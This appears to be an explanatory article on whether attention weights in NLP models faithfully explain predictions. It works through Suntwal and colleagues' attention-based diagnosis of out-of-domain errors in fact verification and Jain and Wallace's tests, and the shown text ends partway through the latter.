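# Attention weights as a diagnosis of out-of-domain errors, and whether attention explains model decisions

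## Attention weights, faithful explanations and changes of domain

Attention is a component of neural networks that lets a model draw more on some parts of its input than on others. The model computes an attention weight between 0 and 1 for each part, usually a word, and the weights over one input add up to 1. The weights are easy to display by shading the words of a sentence, and researchers in natural language processing soon began to treat the words with the highest weights as the reason for a model's prediction.

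Such explanations can help diagnose errors. A model that does well on the kind of text it was trained on often does badly on other kinds, and its attention weights might show which words led to the errors. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights can be interpreted this way.

### How a model computes the weights

Attention entered the field through machine translation. Earlier neural systems encoded each source sentence, whatever its length, as a single vector (a list of numbers) and generated the translation from that vector alone, so their quality dropped quickly as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for every source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation.

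The encoder, the part of the model that turns words into vectors, supplies vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$. A further vector $q$, the query, represents what the model is working on at that moment, such as the translation so far or a question about the text. The model then takes these steps:

$$e_j = a(q, h_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j h_j$$

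A scoring function $a$ compares the query with each vector and returns a score $e_j$, which can be any number. The softmax, the middle formula, exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so every weight $\alpha_j$ is positive and the weights sum to 1. The last formula multiplies each vector by its weight and adds the results. Training adjusts the scoring function along with the rest of the model, so the weights are whatever helped the model predict.

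Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and has the following scores and vectors for the review "the plot drags".

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| plot | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 1) |
| drags | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (−3, 0) |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 11.107, gives the weights. The weighted sum is 0.090 × (0, 1) + 0.245 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (−3, 0), or about (−1.75, 0.335). If the classifier uses only the first number and applies the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, it gives the review a 15% chance of being positive and an 85% chance of being negative.

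The word with the highest weight contributed most to the prediction here, but the weights alone are not enough to show this. "The" has 9% of the weight and contributes nothing, because the first number in its vector is 0. "Plot" has a quarter of the weight and pushes toward the positive label, although the final prediction is negative. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show in which direction a word pushes the prediction.

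The scoring function differs between models. Bahdanau and his co-authors used a small neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design underlying current large language models, multiplies queries by a second set of vectors called keys, and applies the resulting weights to a third set called values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

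Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Without the division by its square root, the dot product performs worse than the neural-network score when $d_k$ is large. In a transformer, every position in the text has its own query, and each layer runs the computation in parallel in many units called heads. LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the small models tested in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 32 heads in each of 16 layers, which makes 512 sets of weights for each position. Anyone who wants one number per word has to decide how to combine them.

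### What a weight belongs to

Bahdanau and colleagues already read attention weights as a measure of importance. They plotted the weights as a greyscale grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and the pattern matched what a bilingual reader would expect. As the system wrote "zone économique européenne", the bright squares fell on "Area", then "Economic", then "European".

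Such a picture puts a word beside each weight, but the model multiplies the weight by the encoder's vector at that position, which may already mix the word with its neighbors. The translation system's encoder consisted of two recurrent networks, one reading the sentence forward and the other backward, each keeping a running summary of what it had read. The vector for any word therefore held information about the whole sentence, mostly about the words nearby.

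Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word* that reading attention as explanation assumes the weight at a position faithfully measures how important the input word there was to the decision. They note that with a recurrent encoder, the weight applies to the word in its context. If the encoder in the film example had blended "plot" into the vector for "drags", the weight of 0.665 would apply to both words in unknown proportions.

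Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT, a 12-layer transformer, mixes information from different words. For each position and layer, they computed how sensitive the vector was to each input word, as a share of the total sensitivity. The original word at a position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions.

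The original word can usually still be recovered after this mixing. In the same study, a linear transformation of the final vectors was enough to identify the right input word, among all the words in its sentence, 93% of the time. The word that labels an attention weight in BERT therefore usually identifies the position correctly, but it is a poor description of what the vector there contains.

Some models avoid the problem, including the one that Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) introduced in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. It judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, by matching words across the two, for instance "cannot sleep" with "awake". The basic version applies attention to plain word vectors and ignores word order, so each weight belongs to a single word. A variant that first blends in the surrounding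 words raised accuracy only from 86.3% to 86.8%. The best-known attempt to diagnose out-of-domain errors with attention used this family of models.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The translation system's attention grids looked right, but they may still misrepresent how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which match what actually produced the model's prediction. In an example from Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, a heat map that highlights parts of an image the model never used is unfaithful, however sensible those parts look.

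An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. In a higher-stakes example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in such a case.

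An explanation can also accurately show what was enough for a model to reach its answer and still seem like nonsense to most people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from questions about a passage, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", yet the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Human readers scored about 32 on the shortened questions, compared with 81 on the full ones.

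Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people cannot check whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it looks reasonable, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out using the correct labels as a guide, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. This second point applies directly to error diagnosis, where every prediction under study is a mistake.

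Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder start from the usual definition of faithfulness, but then ask whether the attention weight falls on words that a human reader would judge relevant to the task, which is a test of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be faithful without exception, and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model, task or kind of input.

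### Gradients and erasure

Testing whether attention weights are faithful takes some other measure of a word's importance to compare them with. An erasure test supplies one by removing something and recording how much the prediction changes. In its commonest form, leave-one-out, the tester deletes a single word $x_i$ from the input $x$ and compares the model's confidence in its original label $y$ before and after:

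$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

If "drags" is deleted from the film review and the softmax is recomputed over the two remaining words, the probability of the negative label falls from 0.85 to 0.32, so the importance of "drags" is 0.53. Deleting "plot" raises that probability to 0.93, so its importance is about −0.08, although it had a quarter of the attention. Testers can also delete several highly ranked words at once, or keep only those and delete the rest. Some remove a word's attention weight but leave the word in place. In the film example, this gives the same result as deleting the word, because no encoder mixes the words. With an encoder that does mix them, the results differ because the neighbors' vectors still contain information about the word.

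Leave-one-out requires a separate run of the model for each word. Gradient-based importance is a substitute that takes less computation. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as a word's vector changes, and one forward and one backward pass compute it for all words. Feng and colleagues multiplied each gradient by the word's vector and found that the result picked the same words for deletion as leave-one-out.

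Both measures are imperfect because they score words one at a time, while a model may respond to combinations. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, deleting a single other word turned "advertisement" from the most important word of a question into the least important. Erasure also produces mangled sentences unlike anything in the training data, and neural models tend to stay overconfident on such inputs. Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with both measures in *Attention is not Explanation*, but declined to call either of them ground truth. Agreement with these measures supports an explanation but does not prove it correct.

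### Domain shift and spurious words

The use of attention weights to diagnose out-of-domain errors developed in work on fact verification, where a model receives a claim and some sentences of evidence and has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) noticed in early experiments that 31 of the 34 statements in their data containing the phrase "American Author" (91%) had the same label.

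"American Author" is a spurious word, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether a claim is true. A model that learns this association will benefit from it as long as the test data contain it too. The association might be of some use in other texts about literature, as Suntwal and colleagues allow, but it is useless in texts about science or entertainment.

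Domain shift is a change in the kind of text between training and use. The same team trained models of Parikh's type on two collections, FEVER, whose claims come with evidence from Wikipedia, and the Fake News Challenge (FNC), whose evidence is much longer. Each collection has its own official scoring, so it is fairer to compare the models on the same test. On FEVER, the model trained on FEVER scored 83.43% and the one trained on FNC scored 41.16%. On FNC, the model trained on FNC scored 68.99% and the one trained on FEVER scored 48.86%.

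Spurious words are only one possible cause of such a drop. The length of the evidence and the mix of labels also changed, since nearly three quarters of the pairs in FNC are unrelated. The team had to split and relabel FEVER's third category to make the two datasets comparable.

There is strong evidence of shortcuts in FEVER. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the claims alone, without the evidence needed to check them. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. General knowledge learned from other text explains little of this, because a simpler claim-only classifier that started from random word vectors still reached 54.1%. Much of the rest came from how annotators wrote false claims, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in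 claims labeled as refuted.

Schuster and colleagues then wrote new claims and evidence so that every phrase occurred equally often with either label. The accuracy of a BERT model given both claim and evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The vocabulary was the same, so a shortcut can fail without any change of subject when the correlation breaks. Dataset builders can also remove many of these cues in advance. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later fact-checking dataset, a model given only the claim scored 0.58, against 0.56 for always choosing the most common label.

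Counts like 31 out of 34 describe a dataset, but they don't show whether a particular model relied on the phrase. Attention weights seem to show this. Suntwal and colleagues compared the words that received the most weight in a model trained on the right domain and in one trained on the wrong domain, and took the difference as a sign of what had misled the second. Jain and Wallace rejected that kind of inference in the same year, and the debate grew large enough that Bibal, Cardon and colleagues wrote a guide to it, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022).

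Researchers still use attention weights to explain model decisions despite the objections. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the attention weights on the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation of a model's statute predictions, and supports this with an erasure test that deletes the most heavily weighted sentences. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still described the status of attention weights as contested. The disagreement is over whether a high attention weight on a word shows that the word drove the model's decision.

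## Comparing the attention of an in-domain and an out-of-domain model

Suntwal and colleagues tested two copies of one model on FEVER examples. The in-domain copy, trained on FEVER, scored 83.43%, and the out-of-domain copy, trained on FNC, scored 41.16%. For the examples that only the in-domain copy got right, the team listed the evidence words that ranked high in the out-of-domain copy's attention but not in the in-domain copy's.

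The in-domain model serves as a reference. Every attention model puts a lot of weight on some words, so a list of one model's most attended words doesn't show which ones are mistakes. Removing the words that a successful in-domain model also attends to should leave the ones that caused the out-of-domain model's errors.

### The two datasets

In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built a collection of 185,445 claims from Wikipedia. Annotators received a sentence from the introduction of a popular page and wrote short claims about the page's subject. They also altered claims, for instance by negating them or replacing one name with another. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then labeled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. Claim writers were instructed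 to name the subject directly and avoid pronouns, so most claims contain a name.

Claims labeled "not enough info" have no recorded evidence, but a model needs some to learn the label. Thorne and colleagues supplied it in two ways, by taking a sentence from the Wikipedia page that best matched the claim or by picking a random sentence from Wikipedia. Random sentences make the task easier because they are more obviously irrelevant. The model that Suntwal's team later used scored 80.82% with sentences from the closest page and 88.00% with random ones.

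FNC comes from a 2017 competition with 50 teams. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS et al., 2018) traces its data to Emergent, a project that debunked rumors. The data cover 300 topics with 5 to 20 news articles each, and Emergent had summarized every article in a headline. The organizers paired each article with all the headlines on its topic, and created unrelated pairs by matching articles with headlines from other topics.

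A model has to decide how an article relates to a headline. For a headline about Gazans fleeing floods after Israel opened dams, an article agrees if it reports the evacuation as fact, disagrees if it centers on Israel's statement that the area has no dams, and discusses the claim if it gives the allegation and the denial without taking a position. An article about Apple is unrelated.

FNC articles average 372 words, whereas fewer than 17% of FEVER claims need more than one sentence of evidence. FNC labels are also less reliable than they look. When Hanselowski and colleagues had five people label 200 pairs, the labelers' agreement was 0.686 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.218 without the unrelated pairs.

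### Matching the labels

FEVER has three labels and FNC has four, so to test an FNC-trained model on FEVER, Suntwal and colleagues treated "agree" as supported and "disagree" as refuted, and merged "discuss" and "unrelated" into "not enough info". The shares in the table come from the label counts for FEVER's training claims and from the Fake News Challenge's data page.

| FEVER label | Matching FNC labels | Share of FNC training pairs | Share of FEVER training claims |
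|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Agree | 7.4% | 55.0% |
| Refuted | Disagree | 1.7% | 20.5% |
| Not enough info | Discuss, unrelated | 91.0% | 24.5% |

For the opposite test, the team had to split FEVER's "not enough info" claims. They labeled claims with evidence from the closest page "discuss", since that evidence was more likely to be on topic, and claims with a random sentence "unrelated". They made 16.86% of these claims "discuss" and 83.14% "unrelated", close to the ratio of the two labels in FNC. The proportions of the other labels still differed widely between the datasets. For example, "agree" covered more than half of the FEVER training claims but only about one in 14 FNC pairs.

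The difference in label frequencies between the training and test data could explain many of the errors, even if no words misled the model. About 91% of the out-of-domain model's training pairs, which came from FNC, had the label "not enough info", and only 840 of the 49,972 had the label "refuted". FEVER's development and test sets contain equal numbers of each label, so a model that always answered "not enough info" would score 33.3%. The out-of-domain model scored 41.16%, only about eight points higher.

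Other training data transferred to FEVER just as badly. Thorne and colleagues tested an existing model of the same kind, trained on pairs of short sentences about everyday scenes, and it scored 38.54%.

### The decomposable attention model

Both copies used the decomposable attention model of Parikh and colleagues, which compares two sentences in three stages. Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be the vectors of the claim words and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ those of the evidence words. The attend stage scores every pair of words, one from each sentence, and converts the scores into attention weights:

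$$e_{ij} = F(a_i)^T F(b_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j$$

$F$ is a small neural network. The weights $w_{ij}$ spread the attention of claim word $i$ over the evidence and add up to 1, and $\beta_i$ is the resulting mixture of evidence words. The model also does the reverse, using the same scores to spread the attention of each evidence word over the claim:

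$$u_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{kj})}, \qquad \gamma_j = \sum_i u_{ij}\, a_i$$

The compare stage joins each word's vector to the mixture it attended to and passes the pair through a second network, $G$:

$$p_i = G([a_i, \beta_i]), \qquad r_j = G([b_j, \gamma_j])$$

In the pair from the previous section, a claim word such as "awake" would meet a mixture consisting mostly of "cannot" and "sleep", and $G$ would record how well they fit. The aggregate stage adds up the results for each sentence and gives both sums to a final network, $H$, which scores the labels:

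$$p = \sum_i p_i, \qquad r = \sum_j r_j, \qquad \hat{y} = H([p, r])$$

Because $p$ and $r$ are sums rather than averages, $r$ tends to grow with the length of the evidence. In the FNC-trained model, $H$ was trained on sums over several hundred words, but on FEVER it received sums over a few dozen. This difference in length could disturb the predictions regardless of which words the evidence contains.

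Thorne and colleagues found some evidence that the model is sensitive to length. When they gave it whole documents instead of the sentences annotators had chosen, its accuracy on the same claims fell from 80.82% to 63.68%. Longer evidence also contains more irrelevant sentences, so length may not explain the whole drop.

### The comparison, step by step

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train one copy of the model on FEVER and one on FNC.
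2. Run both copies on FEVER development examples.
3. Keep the examples that the FEVER-trained copy gets right and the FNC-trained copy gets wrong.
4. For each copy, add up the attention that each evidence word receives.
5. Take the three evidence words with the highest totals in each copy.
6. Keep the words that are in the FNC-trained copy's top three but not in the other's. These are the suspect words.
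7. Count the suspect words by part of speech.

Suntwal and colleagues describe the total in the fourth step only as "cumulative" attention. The natural reading is a sum over the claim words:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_{ij}$$

The model's other weights, $u_{ij}$, would be useless for this purpose, because they add up to exactly 1 for every evidence word.

The third step keeps a large part of the data. The FEVER-trained copy is the only one to succeed on at least 42.27% of the test examples (the difference between the two accuracies) and at most 58.84% (the FNC-trained copy's error rate). If the development examples resemble the test examples, the suspect words come from roughly half of the development examples.

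This example of the steps uses the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" and the evidence against it, "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", both from Thorne and colleagues. Suppose the FEVER-trained copy correctly answers "refuted" and the FNC-trained copy answers "not enough info". The weights below are invented, and the first five rows give those of the FNC-trained copy.

| Claim word | Kauai | is | the | oldest | Hawaiian | Island |
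|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji's | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| largest | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| island | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| is | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Kauai | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total, FNC-trained | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Total, FEVER-trained | 1.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

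The attention weights from each claim word sum to 1, so each copy's totals add up to 5, the number of claim words. The words with the three highest totals are "Kauai", "Island" and "Hawaiian" in the FNC-trained copy, and "Kauai", "Hawaiian" and "oldest" in the FEVER-trained copy. The only suspect word is "Island", which is counted as a noun.

This example does not establish that "Island", which occurs in both sentences, distracted the FNC-trained copy from the clash between Fiji and Hawaii. That copy also had "Hawaiian" in its top three, and it may have answered "not enough info" simply because most of its training pairs had that label. The selection of "Island" as the suspect word also depends on a small difference in attention. In the FEVER-trained copy, "Island" has a weight of 0.80 and "oldest" has 0.85. If 0.03 of the attention moved from "oldest" to "Island", both copies would have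 "Island" in their top three and the example would yield no suspect word.

### Nouns and names

Most of the suspect words were nouns, and 43.10% of the noun phrases were named entities, such as people, places and organizations. Suntwal and colleagues concluded that the out-of-domain model relied on words tied to its training domain. They then tested whether replacing such words with labels for their type improves accuracy on the other dataset.

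Names are a plausible cause of the out-of-domain errors. FNC's training pairs cover only 200 topics, with an average of about 250 pairs each, so a model sees the same people and places repeatedly. It could easily learn to associate some of their names with a label, and those associations would be useless on Wikipedia claims.

Suntwal and colleagues draw conclusions of different strengths from this count. In describing the method, they write that the words point to "potential overfitting". They report in the abstract that most of the attention weight goes to noun phrases, and in the conclusion that attention to domain-specific words considerably affects out-of-domain performance. The count supports only the first, more cautious claim. It covers at most three words per example and only one kind of error, so it does not measure the share of the total weight that nouns receive. It also cannot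 show that the attention caused the errors.

The same group's follow-up, *Towards the Necessity for Debiasing Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Panenghat, Suntwal and colleagues, 2020), compares an ordinary model with one trained on text in which type labels had replaced the names, and lists the most attended words on examples that only the second model got right. For the claim "Trump fired Comey over mishandling of Clinton emails", the ordinary model attended most to "fired" and "Clinton", and answered "agree" when the correct label was "disagree". "Clinton" occurred with "agree" 63.15% of the time and with "disagree" 36.85%, which is consistent with the name having misled the model.

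In another of their examples, the most attended word does not account for the error. For a claim that the U.S. had confirmed a video's authenticity, the model attended most to "U.S." and answered "agree", but the correct label was "discuss". "U.S." occurred with "discuss" 82.35% of the time and with "agree" 17.65%, so a model that followed this association would have been right.

Research on other FNC models suggests different causes. Hanselowski and colleagues found that words like "reports", "said" and "allegedly" led the competition's top three systems to wrongly answer "discuss". The systems also often mistook related articles for unrelated ones when the articles used synonyms for the headline's words. Under the matched labels, both errors would produce "not enough info". Reporting verbs could show up among the suspect words, but a missed synonym would not show up as any particular word.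 This evidence is indirect, because these systems relied mainly on word counts and similar features and did not use decomposable attention.

### What the comparison assumes

The diagnosis depends on four assumptions:

- A word's attention weight tracks its importance to the prediction.
- The weights of two separately trained models are comparable.
- The in-domain model is a sound reference.
- The suspect words caused the errors.

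The model's design is a reason to doubt that a word's attention weight tracks its importance. Evidence word $j$ affects the final decision by two routes. In the first, the weights $w_{ij}$ determine how much of its vector enters the mixtures $\beta_i$, which shape the claim's sum $p$. In the second, the model compares the word with the claim and adds the result, $r_j$, to the evidence's sum $r$. No weight multiplies $r_j$, so each word's result enters that sum in full. The documentation of AllenNLP, the software library whose version of the model Suntwal's team used, describes the same unweighted sums.

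A word's attention total can even fall to almost nothing without any change on the second route. Suppose we add a constant $c$ to all of evidence word $j$'s scores. The weights that form its mixture $\gamma_j$ stay the same:

$$\frac{\exp(e_{ij} + c)}{\sum_k \exp(e_{kj} + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(e_{ij})}{e^c \sum_k \exp(e_{kj})} = u_{ij}$$

The word's contribution $r_j$ therefore stays the same too. But if $c$ is a large negative number, every $w_{ij}$ for that word shrinks toward 0, and so does the total $A_j$. In the Kauai example, "Hawaiian" could drop out of the top three, or even to the bottom of the ranking, and the model could still use it to refute the claim. A high total does mean that a word has a large share in the mixtures on the first route, but the totals leave out part of each word's influence.

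The attention weights for an example add up to the same total in both models, and ranking the words avoids some differences of scale, but one model might classify a claim mainly through $p$, where the weights matter, and the other mainly through $r$. Even two models trained on the same data can distribute their attention differently because of their random starting values. The procedure nevertheless attributes any difference in the top three words to the training domain.

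The FEVER-trained model may also be right for the wrong reasons. Schuster and colleagues showed that classifiers given only the claim can label many FEVER claims correctly. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) similarly reports that RoBERTa, a transformer of the same family as BERT, scores 61.50% from the claim alone and 88.93% with the evidence. On only the supported and refuted claims, it scores 79.09% and 92.24%. Decomposable attention is a different model, but it was trained on the same claims, so the evidence words it attends to most may have little to do with its correct answers. If so, they are not a standard for judging another model's attention.

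The way Suntwal and colleagues split the data may have made this worse. Thorne and colleagues put all claims from one Wikipedia page in the same part of FEVER, so that a model would not meet the same subjects in training and testing. Suntwal and colleagues made their own development set by randomly setting aside about a fifth of the training claims. If they ran the attention analysis on that set, the FEVER-trained model had probably seen other claims about many of the same people and places, and its advantage would come partly from familiarity with the names.

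The hardest assumption to defend from attention alone is that the suspect words caused the errors. The comparison shows only that a model made a mistake and attended to certain words. Both could have a common cause, such as training on long articles, or they could be unrelated. Names are also often the right words to attend to. A model cannot verify a claim about Keanu Reeves without checking that the evidence is about him, so a name could be among the suspect words because the model needed to attend to it.

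### Missing controls

The finding that most suspect words are nouns means little without knowing how common nouns are in the evidence. Suntwal and colleagues illustrate their type labels with an evidence sentence that gives the dates of the A380 airliner's first flight and of its entry into service with Singapore Airlines. By a simple count, 7 of its 21 words are nouns. Two of its six noun phrases are names of things ("the A380" and "Singapore Airlines"), and two more are dates, which the team's software also tags as entities. Named entities therefore make up a third of the noun phrases without the dates and two thirds with them. The reported 43.10% lies between the two, so picking noun phrases at random from sentences like this one could produce a similar figure.

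One sentence cannot settle the base rate, but the missing calculation is simple. It divides the share of nouns among the suspect words by their share among all evidence words:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{share of nouns among suspect words}}{\text{share of nouns among all evidence words}}$$

A lift of 1 would mean that the procedure picks nouns no more often than chance. A lift well above 1 would show that the out-of-domain model's distinctive attention favors nouns, but not that this preference harms the model. Attention in this model aligns words across sentences, and it probably favors nouns over words like "the" and "on" in any domain. The most informative base rate would therefore be the share of nouns among the words that the models attend to most, rather than among all the words in the evidence.

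The procedure also leaves out the examples that the out-of-domain model gets right. Suntwal and colleagues could have found its top three words on those too, again removing the in-domain model's top three. If nouns and names were as common among the remaining words as they are for the errors, attention to them would not distinguish errors from successes. A stricter test would use the examples that only the FNC-trained model gets right, because the same procedure would then treat the FEVER-trained model's words as the suspect ones.

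The subtraction could also be reversed on the examples already selected, to find words in the in-domain model's top three but not in the out-of-domain model's. If these were also mostly nouns, the two models would differ in which nouns they attend to, and an explanation based on excessive attention to nouns would fail. Comparing two copies trained on FEVER from different random starting values would show how many suspect words appear without any change of domain.

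Finally, the analysis covers only evidence words, but the best-documented shortcuts in FEVER, such as "did not", are in the claims. Claim words also affect the decision through the unweighted sum $p$. A model that relied on a phrase in the claim could therefore spread its attention over the evidence in almost any pattern, and the procedure would still return up to three suspect words from the evidence.

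## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

Diagnosing out-of-domain errors from attention weights assumes that the model relied on the words it attended to most. Jain and Wallace noticed that many researchers made this assumption and that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested it. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and swapping in very different weights should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the new weights explain it as well as the old ones, even though they highlight other words.

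In one example, a model gave a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The model's attention weights favored the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favored "was" and left the probability at 0.01. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so an attention heat map that highlights one of them as the reason is misleading.

### The tasks and models

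Jain and Wallace trained models for 12 tasks. Seven involved sorting texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, posts about hockey and baseball, or hospital records of patients with and without diabetes. Four were question-answering tasks, one based on CNN news articles and three on artificial stories. The last used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, as Parikh's model does. The average text length ranged from 8 words in the simplest stories to 2,188 in one set of hospital records.

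Each model had the same parts as the film-review classifier described earlier. The main encoder was recurrent and read the text in both directions, like the one in the translation system. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained models with a simple encoder that transformed each word's vector separately.

Jain and Wallace left out models in which the words of two texts attend to each other, and named Parikh's decomposable attention model as an example. Suntwal and colleagues used this kind of model. Jain and Wallace's SNLI model instead computed a single set of weights over one sentence, using a summary of the other sentence as the query. Their simple-encoder models are the closest match to Suntwal and colleagues' model, because both apply attention to word vectors that have not been mixed with those of surrounding words.

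### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

The first test ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared the result with a ranking by gradient-based importance or by leave-one-out. Jain and Wallace measured the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$ (tau). Of all the pairs of words in a text, $C$ is the number that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders:

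$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was 0.37 with the recurrent encoder. The two rankings agreed on just over two thirds of the word pairs, compared with half by chance. With the simple encoder, $\tau$ was 0.65, so the rankings agreed on more than four fifths of the pairs.

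The table gives the averages for half of the tasks. A range covers the different labels within a task.

| Task | Recurrent encoder: attention and gradients | Simple encoder: attention and gradients | Recurrent encoder: attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
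| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Stories that require two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weak agreement, because it mixes words before the model computes the weights.

The test is fairly lenient because both importance measures ignore the direction of a word's effect. In the film example, ranking the three words by the size of their leave-one-out effects gives the same order as attention, so $\tau$ is 1, even though "plot" pushed the model toward the wrong label.

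The many unimportant words in a text may distort the test. A text of 200 words may have only a handful that matter, and the ranking of the rest is close to random, which lowers $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but doubt that it explains their results. The same noise should weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on most tasks these two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. The exception was SNLI, the task most similar to fact verification.

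Jain and Wallace also concede that attention might agree well with the other measures only on the most important words. The search for suspect words uses only each model's three most attended words, and these could be reliable even if $\tau$ over the whole text is low. They also call the choice of how high $\tau$ should be before anyone trusts attention subjective.

These results are a serious warning against using a recurrent model's attention for diagnosis. On the hockey and baseball posts, attention and importance were almost unrelated, so the top three words by attention could be nearly any words. The simple encoder gives a much better ranking, but the improvement was smallest on SNLI, where $\tau$ only reached 0.53 to 0.59. A list of suspect words also requires a ranking from each of the two models, and an error in either ranking can add a word to the list or remove one.

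### Shuffling the weights

In their second test, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words and left the encoder's results unchanged. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the model's output, which was 0.006 for the film review with "waste". Across the tasks, they found many texts in which one word had a large share of the attention but shuffling barely changed the output.

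Shuffling the weights does matter in the small film example, where no encoder mixes the words. The original weights give the negative label a probability of 85%, and the five other ways of assigning them give between 40% and 87%. But suppose a recurrent encoder had spread the effect of "drags" over the whole review, so that the first numbers in the three vectors were −1.7, −1.8 and −1.75. A weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest inputs, so the probability of the negative label would stay between 84.6% and 85.8% whatever the weights.

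In such a model, the attention weights are irrelevant to the prediction. The word "drags" is still the reason for it, but the deciding step happens in the encoder, before the attention layer. A diagnosis based on these weights could list "the" or "plot" as a suspect word without justification.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the records are very reliable signs of the disease, and that the prediction changes sharply when the model no longer attends to them.

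This exception gives the diagnosis some support, because shortcuts such as "American Author" are also reliable signs of a label in the training data. If attention is more trustworthy when a model depends on a few such words, it may work best in the situation Suntwal and colleagues were looking for. However, Jain and Wallace tested their models only on the kind of text they were trained on, and one task is little evidence for a general rule.

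### Finding very different weights with the same output

Random shuffling shows how typical changes to the weights affect the prediction. In their third test, Jain and Wallace searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. They called the results adversarial attention distributions.

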